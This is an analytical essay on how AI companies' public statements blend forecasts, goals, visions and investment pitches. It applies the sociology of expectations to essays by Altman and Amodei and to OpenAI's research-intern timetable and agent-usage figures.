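# When AI developers' forecasts double as visions and investment pitches

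## How forecasts, goals and visions differ, and what expectations do

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish many statements about the future, including dates by which they expect a capability to exist, research roadmaps, revenue projections, and long essays on what the technology will do for medicine or work. Investors use these statements to price shares, officials cite them when they write policy, and safety researchers plan around them. The same statement often serves several of these purposes, so anyone who wants to learn from it first has to work out what kind of statement it is.

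A sentence in OpenAI's February 2026 investment announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone*, shows the difficulty of telling forecasts, goals and visions apart. It begins "This funding and these partnerships let us do both", where "both" means building computing infrastructure fast enough to meet demand and turning it into products people rely on. It ends with the hope that the funding and partnerships will help the company "move faster on our mission to ensure AGI benefits all of humanity". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

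This statement predicts that the new money will let OpenAI build quickly enough. It also implies a second prediction, with no date, that AGI will arrive. The statement includes an aim, that everyone should benefit, and a sales argument. The sales argument rests on the claim in the previous sentence that "leadership will be defined by who can scale infrastructure fast enough", from which an investor can conclude that the company with the most capital wins and that OpenAI is now that company. The prediction, the aim and the sales argument can fail separately. If the data centers come late, the prediction was wrong. If the benefits go to a few countries, OpenAI has missed its aim without having said anything false. The sales argument succeeds when the money arrives, even if the prediction later proves wrong or OpenAI misses its aim.

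### Four kinds of statement

In the OTexts forecasting textbook section *1.2 Forecasting, planning and goals*, the statisticians Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos write that businesses often confuse forecasts, goals and plans, which are "three different things". They define a forecast as the most accurate prediction that the available information allows. A goal is "what you would like to have happen", and they say that too often nobody has a plan for reaching it.

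Besides forecasts and goals, public statements about AI include visions, which are vaguer than goals, and commitments, which are stricter. Three tests distinguish the four kinds.

| Kind of statement | What would show it wrong | What the speaker owes | Who pays for an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Forecast**: what the speaker thinks will happen | The event does not happen as described | An honest estimate, and a correction when the estimate changes | Mostly the people who acted on it; the speaker loses some reputation |
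| **Goal**: what the speaker is trying to bring about | No outcome can. Evidence that the speaker never tried would show it to be insincere | Effort | Staff and backers, who spent time and money on it |
| **Vision**: a picture of a desirable future, usually without a date or a probability | Almost nothing, since the future in question can always lie further ahead | Nothing definite | People who arranged their plans around the picture |
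| **Commitment**: a statement that binds the speaker to act in a stated way | The speaker keeps it or breaks it; true and false do not apply | The stated act | The speaker, if somebody can enforce it; otherwise whoever relied on it |

OpenAI's announcements include examples of most of these. Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* summarizes a later announcement, in which OpenAI expects its revenue from businesses to equal its revenue from consumers by the end of 2026. This is a forecast, with a quantity and a date, but it is somewhat imprecise because OpenAI decides which customers belong in each group. Forecasters deal with this problem by setting a resolution criterion, a test fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true.

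Adding "aims to" to a forecast turns it into a goal, which OpenAI could miss without having been wrong about anything. English makes it easy to blur the two because "will" can express a prediction, an intention or a promise. A speaker who says "We will have this by 2028" and misses the date can choose afterwards which of the three it was.

"AGI benefits all of humanity" is a vision. Scholars call a vision that a whole society shares and performs in public a sociotechnical imaginary. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, $35 billion of which depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. That agreement is a commitment, because Amazon owes the $35 billion if either happens.

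"Pitch" does not belong in the table because it names a use. Any of the four becomes a pitch when someone uses it to win money, staff, customers or political support. OpenAI could have first written its revenue forecast for an internal budget, and the forecast would have become a pitch only when the company copied it word for word into the announcement. Calling something a pitch does not make it false. A sincere forecaster may have good reason to publicize a forecast that happens to help them.

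The same person with the same information can err in opposite directions, depending on what a forecast is for. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos give an example in OTexts' *4.2 Key principles*. Managers may raise a sales forecast on purpose because spare stock costs less than lost sales. If they will later be judged against the number as a target, they may set it low so that they can beat it. Similarly, an AI company that is raising money has a reason to predict advances that are early and large. It might err the other way with a figure that shareholders will judge it by next quarter.

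### Why belief about the future is worth so much here

The developers whose statements matter most are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google can fund its AI laboratory, DeepMind, largely from its other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent company and must pay for chips, data centers and scarce staff well before the resulting products earn anything.

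OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg. Its monthly revenue of $2 billion makes $24 billion a year, so the new money equals about five years of sales at that rate, and the valuation about thirty-five. Hardly anyone would pay that for the business as it stands, so most of the price reflects investors' judgement about later years and changes when that judgement does.

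Belief in a forecast also raises the value of assets before any of the predicted events happen. In its February announcement, OpenAI said the new valuation had raised the stake of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, to more than $180 billion. Amazon, by contrast, held back $35 billion until a condition is met, so only part of its investment relies on the forecast alone.

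### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists of technology had studied this kind of situation for decades before today's AI companies existed. In the sociology of expectations, which grew out of work in the Netherlands in the early 1990s, they study how statements about a technology's future shape what people do now. Van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), followed expectations at three levels: a research project inside the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. At each level, van Lente found people converting promises into requirements. At AKZO, expectations set the project's research agenda and protected the project.

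This mechanism is now called the promise-requirement cycle. Borup and Konrad (2004) summarize it in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, and Audétat (2022) adds how it ends in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*. The steps below combine both accounts.

1. Somebody makes a broad promise, a diffuse picture of a possible world.
2. Others accept it and ask what the technology would have to do for the picture to come true. Their answers are requirements, far more specific than the promise was.
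3. The requirements justify a protected space: a budget, a project and a team that need not show a finished product for a while.
4. The protection runs out. Having accepted money on the strength of the promise, the promisers now have to produce something concrete. It can fall far short of the original picture, as long as it convinces funders to pay for another round.
5. A new round starts with a new promise, or the money stops.

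The gap between the promise and the actual work may shrink over several rounds, though Borup and Konrad add that it does not always. They contrast research, where the gap can stay open for years, with buying a consumer product, where the buyer soon finds out whether it does what the seller promised.

Van Lente and his supervisor, Arie Rip, developed the idea in 1998, and Audétat borrows their phrase "forceful fiction" for a story that moves people even though nothing in it has happened yet. Part of the force comes from the roles a vision assigns. Borup and Konrad observe that a vision usually contains a script for how developers, users and others will behave. In OpenAI's announcement, developers race to build capacity, the public relies on the products, and humanity benefits. A government that accepts this vision also accepts a role in it, perhaps clearing the way for power stations.

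The cycle sometimes breaks down. Audétat describes technologies that delivered results but lost their funding anyway, because the results did not attract venture capitalists or because they threatened established interests. He also describes fields that keep their credibility and money although the promised breakthrough never comes. He attributes much of this to popularity, because stakeholders find it harder to abandon a promise the more media attention it gets. Vague promises can also delay investment. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of nanotechnology in electronics and drug delivery, found that open-ended promises influenced policy debates, but firms held off investing in concrete products because nobody had specified what customers would eventually want.

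### Moore's law as a timetable

The best-known forecast that people turned into a requirement comes from the chip industry. In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals and predicted that it would continue to do so. At that point this was a plain forecast, extrapolated from a few years of data, although Moore's employer sold chips.

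Disco and van der Meulen (2009) argue that the regularity held because everyone in the industry measured themselves and one another against the predicted value, not because of anything in the technical procedures for making chips. Laboratories planned by the prediction and put in extra effort when a chip looked likely to fall short on the expected date. Firms used it to decide whether to develop products, such as calculators and compact disc players, that needed chips nobody could yet make. Governments in Japan, the United States and Europe paid subsidies to help their own companies keep up.

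This works because of what each firm believes about the others. A chip maker that expects its rivals to double transistor counts on schedule has to do the same or lose its customers, and the rivals reason the same way. Firms need only believe that competitors will keep to the schedule, not that it is a law of nature, and once enough of them believe this, it becomes true. By the early 1990s, the forecast had become a shared goal with a timetable. The pace had become harder to sustain, and the American industry wrote the expectation into a National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which coordinated research across all the technologies that each new generation of chips would need.

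In *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, van Gerven quotes Moore as saying that he eventually grew comfortable with the name "Moore's law" because the law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". The sociologist Donald MacKenzie called economics an engine, not a camera, meaning that economists help to make the markets they describe. The historian Cyrus Mody, in *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, calls Moore's law "the same kind of thing".

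The standard account is now that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) and IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* both give this account. The latter argues that nothing about the law was inevitable and credits engineers' work and market incentives. The account is plausible but hard to test, since there was no comparable chip industry without Moore's law. Some critics go further and argue that the law never described the industry accurately and so cannot have driven it.

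The critics are right, at least, that the wording of Moore's law has changed. According to Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore himself slowed the rate in 1975 to "a doubling every two years, rather than every year". The quantity has changed too, since Moore counted components and Mollick's article introduces the law as a prediction about the speed of computers. A forecast is easier to keep true when its rate and subject can both change, so some of the law's famous accuracy comes from these revisions.

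The chip industry adopted Moore's forecast as a timetable, and thousands of engineers worked to make it hold, so its success is mainly evidence about them. If it had held while nobody paid attention to it, that would have been evidence of Moore's insight into chips. Economists have formal models of self-fulfilling forecasts, and these apply to AI companies as well. One difference is that chip makers could count transistors, while an industry that used "AGI by 2030" as its timetable would first have to agree on what to count.

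### Who doubts and who believes

The expectations behind Moore's law were met, but early hopes of transplanting pig organs into people were disappointed, and that case shows more about who believes a promise and when. For *A Sociology of Expectations*, the sociologists Nik Brown and Mike Michael (2003) interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and a patients' representative in Britain, and ran focus groups with members of the public. In the early 1990s the field had seemed close to success. Genetic engineers had found ways to mark pig tissue with human immune traits, and one leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. But when researchers got past the first and most violent form of rejection, they met further immune barriers. A decade later the people who had believed in the field spoke of it with some embarrassment. A kidney surgeon recalled a prominent scientist's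 talk of "clinical trials next week that sort of stuff" and thought that a drug company had bought the idea.

To explain who had believed what, Brown and Michael borrow the certainty trough from MacKenzie, who proposed it in a 1990 book on missile guidance. The trough is a curve that plots people's uncertainty against their distance from where the knowledge is made. Those closest, who have watched experiments go wrong, are quite uncertain. Those furthest away, including rivals and people with moral or political objections, are uncertain too. Uncertainty is lowest in between, among people who use and depend on the knowledge without having seen it made.

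Brown and Michael found that some of the strongest claims about pig organs came from scientists who worked on them, which the certainty trough would not predict. This complicates the rule that readers of company forecasts should trust researchers' doubts over executives' confidence. Brown and Michael explain that such scientists hold two roles. As researchers they know the weak points of the knowledge they produce, but as entrepreneurs raising money they use their own results and speak with a user's certainty. They can switch between the two roles without feeling any contradiction, voicing doubts in private and promise in public. The head of an AI laboratory fits this description well, so the confidence of a public statement is a poor guide to what the same person would say in a research meeting.

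*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) offers some direct evidence of this in AI. It draws on interviews with 25 British AI specialists, mostly conducted between 2017 and 2019. They complained that hype could damage their research by leading people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted that they often made slightly exaggerated promises to secure funds. The group was small, the interviews predate ChatGPT, and the specialists were competing for tiny sums compared with OpenAI's funding. But the interviews do show that experts can knowingly exaggerate their promises, and that they may resent the general hype while adding to it.

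Brown and Michael argue that entrepreneurs gain at once when expectations push up a share price, while investors, patients and policymakers bear the consequences if the promise fails years later, by which time the entrepreneurs may have moved on to another field. They conclude that little restrains exaggeration. Audétat agrees that almost no one has to answer for an undelivered promise unless somebody proves fraud, as prosecutors did with the blood-testing company Theranos. This may be too pessimistic about large investors, since Amazon reduced some of its risk by setting conditions tied to OpenAI's future. Patients, voters and most small shareholders cannot set such conditions.

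One weakness of the pig-organ study is hindsight. One surgeon conceded that he was "being wise after the event". Brown and Michael therefore also asked their interviewees about stem cells, a newer field whose outcome was still unknown. The answers divided roughly by distance from the laboratory. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute, where Dolly the sheep was cloned, expected stem cells to meet the same obstacles and attributed the optimism to money, saying "the pressure is to hype". The kidney surgeon, further from the new work, thought that stem cells would move quickly, since nature would not resist them as it had resisted pig kidneys. The numbers are very small, but the answers fit the trough, and Brown and Michael collected them before the results were in.

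*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), an editorial by four of the people who had built the field, brought these lines of research together for a journal on technology strategy. Audétat counts it among the works that established two of the field's basic ideas: expectations depend on the position of whoever holds them, and they are performative, meaning that they change the behavior of the people who hear them.

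### Whether any of this shows which expectations are true

The obvious complaint about studying what predictions do is that it leaves open whether they will come true. Brown and Michael openly set that question aside. They want to move from "looking into the future to looking at the future", which means studying predictions as things people make and use. Their approach can show that OpenAI's announcement attracts capital, coordinates suppliers and hands out roles, but not whether AGI is near.

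The vocabulary of expectations describes Moore's law and pig kidney transplants equally well, so it could not have been used to predict which would succeed. Both began as promises, attracted money and effort, and had believers who depended on the work without doing it. Moore's law came true, while pig kidney transplants did not arrive in the time their backers had given. Much of the difference came from how silicon and the human immune system behave. The vocabulary can also be misused to discount a claim because the speaker profits from it. That is a mistake in reasoning, since people with something to sell are sometimes right.

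Philosophers who assess new technologies have to judge promises before the outcome is known. Alfred Nordmann and Rip had asked for "reality checks" on such promises. Nordmann worried about arguments that first suppose a technology might exist and, a few lines later, assume it will. In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) share this worry but think that checking technical possibility covers too little. They point out that we can only know in hindsight, if ever, whether an expectation is true. Its plausibility can be examined now, so they split the expectation into three claims to assess it.

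Their example is a chip that would let men test their sperm at home. Its supporters would have to claim that it will work, counting cells by the change in electrical resistance as each one passes under an electrode, that men will use it and it will fit into medical practice, and that it answers a real need, since thousands of Dutch couples seek help every year. To check the first claim, they advise going to the laboratory and the scientific journals, where researchers have to persuade their peers and cannot rely on the audience's ignorance. The claim about need usually goes wrong by assuming that people will want in the future what they want today, and seldom by being too futuristic.

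OpenAI's announcement can be divided in the same way. It makes a claim about feasibility, that enough computing capacity can be built in time, which engineers and electricity planners can examine. It makes a claim about use, that people will rely on the products, for which subscriber numbers already provide some evidence. It also makes a claim about what is desirable, that the result will benefit all of humanity, and evidence for the other two claims, however strong, does not support this one. Much of a pitch's strength comes from making an unsupported claim seem credible by presenting it with a well-supported one, so separating the claims is useful even for someone who cannot say which will come true.

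The sociology of expectations can also help professional forecasters. Borup and Konrad note that expectations are the raw material of formal foresight exercises, though hardly anyone had studied them in that role. Van Lente's later paper, *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, takes up the connection and describes technical fields as full of informal anticipation. Suppose a ministry asks ten experts when AGI will arrive and they give similar dates. If all ten have been reading the same companies' announcements, the ministry may have counted one estimate ten times. Knowing how the dates circulated shows how much independent evidence there is, though not which date is right.

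The reply answers only part of the objection. Lucivero and colleagues treat a claim as plausible when a particular audience finds it credible, given what that audience knows. By that standard, pig organs were plausible in 1993. To find out whether a speaker's forecasts deserve belief, someone has to record them with their dates and check them later.

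## Two essays about the future by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 23, 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "The Intelligence Age", an essay of about a thousand words, on his personal website. Eighteen days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the same subject that is more than ten times as long. Both essays give a rough date for AI that surpasses people, so they belong in any record of company forecasts. Most of their content does not, because it consists of goals and visions. The table sorts their main claims. Altman's words come from Cyzone's *Sam Altman最新雄文*, a Chinese news article that reprints his English text in full.

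| Author | Claim | Kind | The author's own hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | Superintelligence "in a few thousand days" | Forecast | It is only "possible", and "it may take longer" |
| Altman | AI assistants will "soon" do tasks such as coordinating medical care | Forecast, undated | None |
| Altman | Computing cheap enough to give AI to as many people as possible | Goal | Without enough infrastructure, AI becomes "mostly a tool for rich people" |
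| Altman | "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now" | Vision | Prosperity does not necessarily make people happy |
| Amodei | Powerful AI "as early as 2026" | Forecast | It could take much longer |
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | Forecast, conditional | A guess, probably wrong in its details |
| Amodei | 20 percent annual growth in developing countries | Goal | "not what happens by default" |
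| Amodei | An "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the upper hand | Vision | "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely" |

Neither man committed his company to do anything.

Altman's sentence about superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, drew the most attention. He wrote that it was possible in "a few thousand days". The technology writer M.G. Siegler calculated the dates this allows in *An AI Call to Arms*. Three thousand days, the minimum for that phrase, would end in December 2032, and ten thousand days in February 2052. Even 2052 is not a deadline, because Altman said only that superintelligence was possible by then. He was confident that "we'll get there", but he gave no date for that.

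Press coverage did not always keep Altman's hedges. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, kept the "could", but The Verge's *Anthropic’s CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* (2024) has him stating that the world *will* have superintelligence in that time. On the day he published the essay, Altman told an interviewer that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was "not a literal statement, but it's a nice aspiration", according to Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024). Readers who missed the interview could easily have taken the phrase for a price forecast.

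Amodei defines his terms more carefully. He uses "powerful AI", his preferred term for AGI, to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He sets aside when it will arrive and asks what would happen in the 5 to 10 years afterwards.

He bases his forecast for biology on the rate of major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He estimates that about one is made each year and that together they drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, and some come decades late. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. He infers that a shortage of talent limits the rate of discovery more than slow experiments do, and guesses that powerful AI could raise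 it at least tenfold, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that AI could compress a hundred years of progress into one, because some experiments depend on the results of others and living cells take time to grow.

The whole argument depends on the tenfold figure, which is a guess. His reasons don't fully support some of his other numbers either. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, and suggests that reductions of 95 percent or more seem possible. A 2 percent annual decline would cut death rates by 64 percent over 50 years and 87 percent over 100, so the rest would have to come from the better drugs he hopes for.

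Amodei is less confident in his forecasts the further they get from laboratory science. He makes a "basic prediction" about biology, but is "hopeful, though not confident" about economic growth in poor countries. He sees no strong reason to think AI inherently favors democracy, and admits that his ideas for improving government "may be unrealistically utopian".

### Barkett's close reading

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) analyzes the two essays as sociotechnical imaginaries, the society-wide visions mentioned earlier. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed that idea to compare countries, including South Korea and its plans for nuclear power. Barkett takes three claims from their work. An imaginary describes how people ought to live as well as what will happen. It exists because institutions keep performing it in public. Once it is established, one possible future starts to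 look like the only one, and people stop arguing about the alternatives.

Barkett argues that companies can produce imaginaries too, since a chief executive's essay addressed to humanity serves the same function as a government's science policy addressed to citizens. However, voters can hold a government to account, but not a company. Barkett adds the idea of a vanguard vision, from Stephen Hilgartner and colleagues, in which the people closest to a new technology claim the right to define which futures are possible and desirable. Altman and Amodei both fit this description. Their essays describe benefits to the poor and the sick, who had no part in writing them.

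Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, which examines how word choices, omissions and the speaker's position shape what a text conveys. Barkett chose these two essays because they are the same kind of document, appeared weeks apart, and came from rivals with different attitudes to risk. After reading each essay separately, Barkett compared them and found four rhetorical operations common to both.

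1. Self-exemption: the author rejects the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and goes on to predict cures for most diseases and a doubled human lifespan.
2. Teleological naturalization: the author presents the results of particular decisions as the next step in history. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age.
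3. Qualified acknowledgment: the author admits a risk and folds it into an optimistic story. Altman concedes that labor markets will be disrupted, then remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
4. Implicit indispensability: the author describes a future that seems to require his company while hardly mentioning the company. Barkett points to a "we" that slides between humanity and the firm.

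The first operation is easy to see in Amodei's essay, and Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped* pointed it out within days. It is much harder to find in Altman's. Barkett cites Altman's concession that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", but this admits a risk without disowning prophecy, so it belongs under the third operation.

Barkett quotes Altman's three-word history of the field, "deep learning worked", as proof that he hides the choices people made. But Altman's next sentence includes one of those choices, "we dedicated increasing resources to it", and he goes on to ask for more resources.

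Barkett's weakest claim is that the concessions in the two essays carry no weight. Barkett offers a reasonable test: a hedge matters if it narrows the claims that follow or opens up real alternatives. Amodei's opening disclaimers may well fail this test, but his later ones pass, because he predicts advances in biology, only hopes for growth, and then describes a fight that democracies could lose. Barkett nevertheless lists the growth scenario among the things Amodei "projects", although Amodei called it a dream scenario and a possible goal. In October 2024 Axios had already found Amodei's tone humble next to Altman's. Barkett notes this difference but treats it as one of style.

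Barkett concludes from the similarities that something about the firms' position draws their leaders toward this kind of vision. He argues that competitors have an incentive to sound different, so if they sound alike, individual strategy cannot be the whole explanation. But Amodei could have read Altman's essay before finishing his own, and Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the similarity. The study also has no comparison with a similar firm whose leader writes differently. Barkett adds that it covers only two documents and has no evidence about how readers responded, so it can show what the essays attempt but not whether they succeeded.

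### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), published a few months earlier, is a broader and angrier account that surveys statements by many people in the industry. Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" to describe promises to transform civilization at some undefined time. Such promises are nearly impossible to check, so they can attract money for much longer than ordinary hype, which surrounds a product and fades when the product disappoints. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype. Four concern what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will come and what it will be worth. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

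Sociotechnical fictions make these uncertainties bearable. They are imagined things, described in metaphors, scenarios and technical papers, and people do not recognize them as fiction because they come with the authority of science. Belsunces Gonçalves considers AGI the largest of them today.

Belsunces Gonçalves and Barkett disagree mainly about what drives the talk. Barkett attributes it to the position of the two firms and sets aside whether their predictions are accurate. Belsunces Gonçalves attributes it to venture capital, which profits from backing things that do not yet exist, and to a political program hostile to democratic regulation. He also calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". His evidence is disagreement among researchers, which does not establish that AGI is infeasible. His argument about vague dates would work just as well without this claim.

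The term "deep hype" fits Altman's essay better than Amodei's. Altman's "a few thousand days" is vague enough to cover decades. Amodei gives skeptics something to check by writing "as early as 2026", listing abilities and setting a 5-to-10-year timeframe, although he can fall back on his caveat that it could take "much longer".

### What the funding rounds can show

Both companies were raising money that autumn. According to the news site OODA Loop, reports that OpenAI was seeking $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion appeared nearly two weeks before reports of Anthropic's plans. On September 23, the day of Altman's essay, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly in early talks to raise new funding* (2024) relayed a report that Anthropic hoped for a valuation of up to $40 billion and would present to investors at a Morgan Stanley conference in October. On October 2, OpenAI's *New funding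 to scale the benefits of AI* (2024) announced that the company had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, including the new money. Amodei's essay followed on October 11.

The Verge concluded from these facts that Amodei's essay was "a pitch for investors". The timing shows that both men had a financial reason to describe a spectacular future, and that investors were listening. It is much weaker evidence that the essays changed anything. If the $150 billion valuation reported for OpenAI in early September excluded the new investment, adding the $6.6 billion raised gives almost exactly the final $157 billion, so the price did not change after Altman published his essay. Amodei's essay had more chance to affect Anthropic's funding talks because they were at an early stage.

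How likely it is that the timing was deliberate depends partly on how often an essay would land near a funding round by accident. Suppose that a chief executive who times essays to funding always publishes within a month of a round, and that one who ignores funding does so a fraction *p* of the time. Seeing an essay near a round then multiplies the odds of deliberate timing by 1/*p*. If *p* is one half, the odds double. If it is nine tenths, they hardly change. For these companies *p* is probably high, because they raise money often. Anthropic took $2.75 billion from Amazon in March 2024, and by May 2026 it was seeking at least $30 billion more, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026). Belsunces Gonçalves writes that AGI timelines often follow funding cycles, but he does not test this, and one forecast on his own list fits the pattern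 badly. In 2011, long before the giant rounds, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028.

Siegler considered the funding round and the launch of OpenAI's o1 model as explanations for the essay's timing, but thought the most likely one was the United Nations General Assembly, whose general debate opened the next day. He read the essay as Altman asking governments for power stations and chips, which would still make it a pitch, but to a different audience.

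### Signal, conviction or authority

The simplest explanation of the essays is that they are rational signals, with talk of inevitability supporting the valuation and talk of curing diseases keeping regulators friendly. Barkett calls this reading "not wrong" but incomplete. A public essay is also a poor way to reach the few investors in a private round. O'Brien (2024) reports in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding* that the backers included Microsoft and Nvidia, which could judge OpenAI's technology for themselves. An essay may do more to win over recruits, officials and investors in later rounds.

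A company's need for capital does not fully explain this style either. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, on AGI curing terrible diseases and finding new energy sources, after which people would colonize the galaxy. Hassabis depends far less on outside investors than Altman and Amodei do, although he too competes for staff and for a share of Google's budget.

Both men may believe what they wrote, and there is decent evidence that Amodei does. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he described how he and his future co-founders noticed in 2019 and 2020 that models improved predictably with more computing power and data, at a time when training one cost $1,000 or $10,000. His conviction therefore predates Anthropic. But we would expect conviction from anyone who left a job to start an AI company, so it is little evidence that he is right. Sincerity also does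 not rule out a pitch, since the pig-organ researchers in Brown and Michael's study could be sincere scientists and salesmen at once.

Barkett's own explanation is that a chief executive who writes about the fate of civilization gains authority by doing so, because the writing helps to establish that humanity's technological future has stewards and that he is one of them. If so, requiring companies to disclose their interests would not solve the deeper problem. Testing this explanation would require evidence that the essays made readers trust the companies more, which Barkett does not have. Altman, at least, already had much of this authority. He had testified to the US Senate on AI rules in May 2023, sixteen months before his essay. The essays may have helped to maintain authority that came largely from ChatGPT's success.

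### Later essays

Both men have since brought their dates closer, and Amodei has turned to warnings. In "The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025, Altman no longer counted in thousands of days but wrote that humanity "is close to building digital superintelligence" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). The same year, Big Technology reports, Amodei predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, whereas in 2024 he had expected people to stay economically useful in the short term. His next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage "which will test who we are as a species". Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier views, and Amodei had said in 2024 that he would mostly keep talking about risks. Warnings can also help sell AI because,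 as the AI Now Institute argues, they portray it as all-powerful. In a passage of the new essay that Glenn Lockwood quotes, Amodei also writes that AI may be "only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor without human help. In 2024 he had thought that AI would probably help to create more powerful AI, but he put this in a footnote and expected the effect to be smaller than readers might imagine.

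## OpenAI's dates for an automated researcher and the contract value of AGI

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a long restructuring and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. On a livestream that day, Sam Altman said "We think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an automated, intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In a post on X about the livestream, he called these "internal goals" and added, "We may totally fail at this goal." He also wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models.

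The X post states a goal more candidly than most companies would. The livestream sentence is a forecast, but a weak one. Altman gave no probability, and "plausible" could mean a one-in-five chance or an even one, so missing the date would not have shown him wrong. Elsewhere in the livestream, he also called the 2028 system a "goal". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports him saying that OpenAI would rather spell out what such a researcher is than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

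Journalists presented the dates as firmer than Altman had. Bellan (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* that OpenAI was "tracking toward" both systems, which sounds like a report of progress. The Information credited Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, with a "very specific prediction". Altman later adopted the stronger reading himself. Constantin (2026) reports in *'We now have an AI research intern'* that on September 29, 2026, he told 2,500 developers that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the first goal within 12 months. OpenAI could have pointed to Altman's warning that it might totally fail if it had missed the date, but because it met the date, he could present the same statement as a correct prediction.

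The dates also had some use as a pitch. *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* (Shah, 2025) connects them with the restructuring, which gave OpenAI new ways to raise capital. But a company explaining its new structure would naturally explain its research plans too, so announcing both on the same day is poor evidence that OpenAI chose the timetable to please investors.

There is better evidence that the goals changed what OpenAI did. Altman called them the "core thrust of our research program". Pachocki later wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it more, but had put this aside because automating AI research was more urgent. The promise had become a requirement, much as van Lente found at AKZO, although OpenAI both made the promise and imposed the requirement.

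### What OpenAI counted as an intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal, a research intern, "according to our measurements". The announcement came in *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how OpenAI's staff use AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

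This definition is fairly modest. Someone else has to specify the task, and because the system works under human direction, it can need a lot of help and still qualify. The definition also omits the hundreds of thousands of GPUs mentioned in Altman's X post, the only number an outsider might have checked. OpenAI did not state how often the system had to succeed on a task lasting several days, so readers cannot tell how far above or below the threshold it was in a given month, such as June.

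The post's most widely repeated figure is that by mid-August the research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays," each eight hours of an agent running, for every workday of human labor. The growth was fast, since total agent running time had been below total human working time before June. But the ratio measures only time spent, and OpenAI did not estimate how much an hour of agent time is worth. If it is worth a fraction *q* of a researcher's hour, the agents add 3.1*q* days of work for each human day. That is equivalent to three extra colleagues per researcher if *q* is 1, or about an hour and a quarter of extra work per researcher each day if *q* is one twentieth.

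Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that the figure can easily sound like extra researchers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, makes OpenAI's account more impressive in two ways. He treats the figure as output, writing that the agents produce more than three days of "research output" per human day. He also writes that several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, whereas OpenAI said that several teams had seen attendance fall and that one had stopped.

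OpenAI also reported that its median researcher, ranked by agent use, consumed more than $600 of computing a day at the prices it charges customers, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Staff evidently find agents worth using, at least when they don't pay for them. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI noted that its computing supply had also grown a great deal, which alone would let people run more experiments, and it expected overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

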